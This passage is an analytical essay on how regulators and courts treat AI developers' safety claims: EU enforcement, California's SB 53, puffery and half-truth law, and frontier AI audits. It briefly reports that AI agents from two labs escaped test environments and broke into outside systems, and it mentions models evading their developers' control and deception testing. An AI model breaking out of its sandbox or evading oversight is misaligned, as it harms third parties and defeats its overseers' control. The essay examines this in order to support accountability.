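The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Some went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data. Others concerned model security, testing by independent experts and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk were also sent questions about their additional duties.

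The Commission then turned to the incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside systems during tests, covered in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (14 October 2026). On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies more questions, including how many incidents there had been and which were in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had no overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

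"How many incidents were there?" is a good question because the answer can be wrong, as Anthropic's first count was. A company that negligently gave the Commission a wrong count could face a fine.

KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the Commission had the companies' replies by 24 November and had imposed no penalty by early December. Unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Act exempts some research, which complicates the case because the break-ins happened during tests, but the sources said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment.

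The questions Virkkunen described are about testing, monitoring and incidents, not the wording of safety claims. A formal investigation could still examine the claims through the Model Reports. If either company had listed an escape from a test environment as a condition that would undermine its justification, the summer's events would have been a reason to update its report. If it hadn't, the Commission could ask whether such an escape was foreseeable.

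A remark by Virkkunen also shows why a developer might hesitate to be frank with regulators. In October, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, she said that companies' warnings about the dangers of AI could be part of their marketing, but that a company that calls its system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. Her position is reasonable, but if a definite warning leads to calls for a ban and "we cannot rule out danger" doesn't, developers will prefer the weaker statement.

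### California's ban on misleading statements

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved that September, applies more directly to what developers tell the public. Developers must publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, when they release a new frontier model (one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations). The report must give basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

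The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control. This definition is precise enough for a developer to make a testable forecast, such as "the chance that Heron causes such an incident within a year is below one in ten thousand". But the law doesn't require the report to state a probability, a threshold or a result that would change the conclusion, so a developer whose assessment concluded that the risk was "low" can summarise it that way.

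SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

The table shows how the ban might apply to four invented statements about Heron.

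| Statement | What would make it false | What could make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Heron is safe, or our tests missed something | Nothing, once the tests have come back clean | The developer knows that its tests were faulty |
| The risk of catastrophe is low | The developer believes that the risk is high | An internal estimate is far above what readers would understand by "low" |
| Heron gave no usable weapons instructions in 200 tests | The logs contain a case in which it did | The developer left out another 200 tests with worse results |
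| Every conversation passes through our weapons filter | Some conversations bypass it | Staff have set the filter to block almost nothing |

If either of the last two statements is false, an investigator with the logs can show it. To act against the first two, the state would mostly have to show what the developer knew or believed. SB 53 would help with this because it requires developers to keep unredacted copies of redacted documents for five years and bars them from punishing employees who work on these risks for reporting violations to the attorney general. An employee who had seen an internal estimate of 10 percent could reveal that the published "low" was insincere.

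The good-faith exception makes the ban harder to enforce, but it also removes one reason to be vague. Without it, a developer that honestly miscounted its tests and published "200 tests" might break the law, while one that published a vague claim such as "low" would be safe. With the exception, a careful developer can publish an exact number with less legal risk. But the exception also protects vague claims, so it doesn't discourage them.

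SB 53's civil penalty is modest. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of the revenue of any company large enough to be subject to it. Smaller frontier developers are also banned from making misleading statements, but the penalty doesn't apply to them. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. An earlier version of the bill had a maximum of $10 million and no good-faith exception, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the amendments.

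Large developers must also publish a framework that describes how they define dangerous capabilities and respond to them, and the state can penalise them for not following it. This also encourages vague promises, because "we will add safeguards if Heron takes control of 20 percent of our test networks" is easier to break than "we will add safeguards as appropriate". But a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, so it can't quietly replace a specific promise with a vague one.

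### Puffery

American courts have long distinguished statements of fact from vague praise, which they call puffery. They reason that no sensible person relies on a boast, so puffery usually can't support a claim for false advertising or securities fraud, even if the praise was undeserved.

In the leading advertising case, Pizza Hut sued Papa John's over its slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza", and a jury found the slogan misleading. A federal appeals court reversed the judgment in 2000. It held that the slogan alone was puffery, because nobody can measure whether a pizza is "better". The court found that the slogan became more factual in advertisements comparing Papa John's sauce and dough with its rivals', but Pizza Hut hadn't proved that this affected customers' decisions. "We build AI responsibly" would probably count as puffery on a poster, but next to a table comparing several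 companies' test results, it could become a claim that a court can check.

The securities cases involve statements more like AI developers' claims about their procedures. The insurer Cigna told investors that it had policies and procedures for complying with the rules on government health plans. A regulator later found serious violations, the share price fell, and investors sued. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court held that the statements were too generic for investors to rely on. The investors would have had a much stronger case if Cigna had claimed to handle 99 percent of complaints on time when its records showed 60 percent.

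A lawyer who edits a system card can reduce the developer's legal exposure by replacing "below one in a thousand" with "low", but this removes most of the information in the sentence.

It is less clear whether a court would treat "the risk from Heron is low" as puffery, a vague boast that readers know to ignore. The sentence is vague, but it gives the judgement of the people who know the model best, and governments and customers rely on it. A court might therefore treat it as an opinion, which can be misleading even if it is sincere.

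### Half-truths

The main legal check on puffery is that a true statement can be unlawful if it misleads by what it leaves out. In 1942 *Reader's Digest* published tests of several cigarette brands and concluded that the differences between them were too small to matter to smokers. Old Gold had slightly less nicotine and tar than the others, so its maker, Lorillard, advertised that an independent test had found it lowest in both, but left out the magazine's conclusion that the differences didn't matter. In 1950 a federal appeals court upheld the Federal Trade Commission's order against the advertisements.

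A developer could do the same with a table of test results. "Heron had the lowest deception rate of five leading models" could be true even if chance could easily explain the differences between the models.

The leading case on opinions is *Omnicare*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2015. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had told investors that it believed its contracts were legal, and the government later accused it of taking kickbacks. The Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong. But the opinion can still mislead if the speaker omits important facts about its basis. If a company says it believes its conduct is lawful, for example, investors may assume it has asked a lawyer.

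By the same reasoning, "we believe the risk from Heron is low" could mislead readers if the developer had never tested for the most serious danger, or if outside testers had told the developer that they disagreed. *Omnicare* concerned documents for selling securities, so it doesn't automatically apply to system cards. It also requires the person who sues to identify the particular facts that the speaker left out, which is difficult because those facts are usually inside the company.

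Saying that something "may" happen can be a half-truth if the speaker knows it already has. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Google's parent company, Alphabet. They alleged that it had warned of security problems as a mere possibility when it had already discovered one in its social network. A developer that writes "our tests may have missed something" after learning that they did could face a similar argument.

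Half-truth liability doesn't always make claims more informative, because the easiest defence is to add caveats. A developer worried about omitting something can say that tests have limits, conditions change and results may differ. These caveats are all true, but together they can leave a reader with almost no information. Saying nothing is often safer still, since the Supreme Court confirmed in 2024 that a pure omission, unlike a half-truth, doesn't violate the main rule against misleading investors. SB 53 limits this option by requiring large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments, but it doesn't require their executives to discuss catastrophic risk in interviews.

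### What does an auditor have to check?

An outside audit could make up for some of this vagueness, but checking procedures is different from checking claims. Suppose Heron's safety framework calls for 500 deception scenarios and a review by senior staff. An auditor of procedures confirms that the staff ran all 500 and signed the review, which would be true even if the scenarios had almost no chance of detecting deception. An auditor of claims would test whether "Heron rarely deceives users" is true, either by giving the scenarios to copies of Heron trained to deceive or by writing new ones.

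SB 53 requires neither kind of audit. A large developer has to describe its approach to using third parties and disclose how far they were involved, so it could comply by disclosing that it used none. The EU's Code normally requires signatories to involve independent evaluators who test the model itself, or to justify not doing so. Signatories must include any available reports by these evaluators in the Model Report, as far as confidentiality allows. After release, they must give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to or safer than one already found acceptable. A developer normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

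New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced that the state could sue large developers for making false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like California's penalty, this one applies to false statements, so it gives the state little power over a claim that can't be false. Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. How much these help readers of safety claims will depend on whether the auditors examine the claims or only check whether developers follow their own procedures. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no penalty under the accord itself.

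Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that auditors should both verify a company's safety and security claims and assess its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Auditors would choose their own measures rather than just confirm the company's results. They would examine the whole organisation, because a model can cause harm inside a company even if it is never released.

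The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

- Level 1 matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly assess a particular system. The researchers recommend this level as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- Level 2 gives auditors more access to private information and makes them less dependent on the company's word. It also covers risks across the company. The researchers want the leading developers to reach it soon.
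- Levels 3 and 4 would take still less on trust. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

These levels would help readers interpret a clean audit, much as a test's sensitivity helps them interpret a clean result. If Heron's developer were hiding a bad test, a level 1 audit could easily miss it, but a level 4 audit should catch it. A higher audit level doesn't make the claim more specific, though.

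Brundage and colleagues' expiry rule would do more to make audits falsifiable. Auditors would state each finding's assumptions and the conditions under which it is valid, and the finding would lapse automatically once an important assumption no longer held. This is stricter than the EU's Code, which requires a developer to update its report within a reasonable time but relies on the developer to notice the change. If auditors also published these conditions, anyone who used Heron could find out that its audit had lapsed.

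Auditors also have an incentive to be vague, particularly if the company they audit pays them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial relationships and wait before taking jobs in the industry. They also recommend a body to accredit auditors and hold them accountable, similar to the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Such a body could check whether auditors' past findings were correct, but only if the findings were specific enough to be proved wrong.
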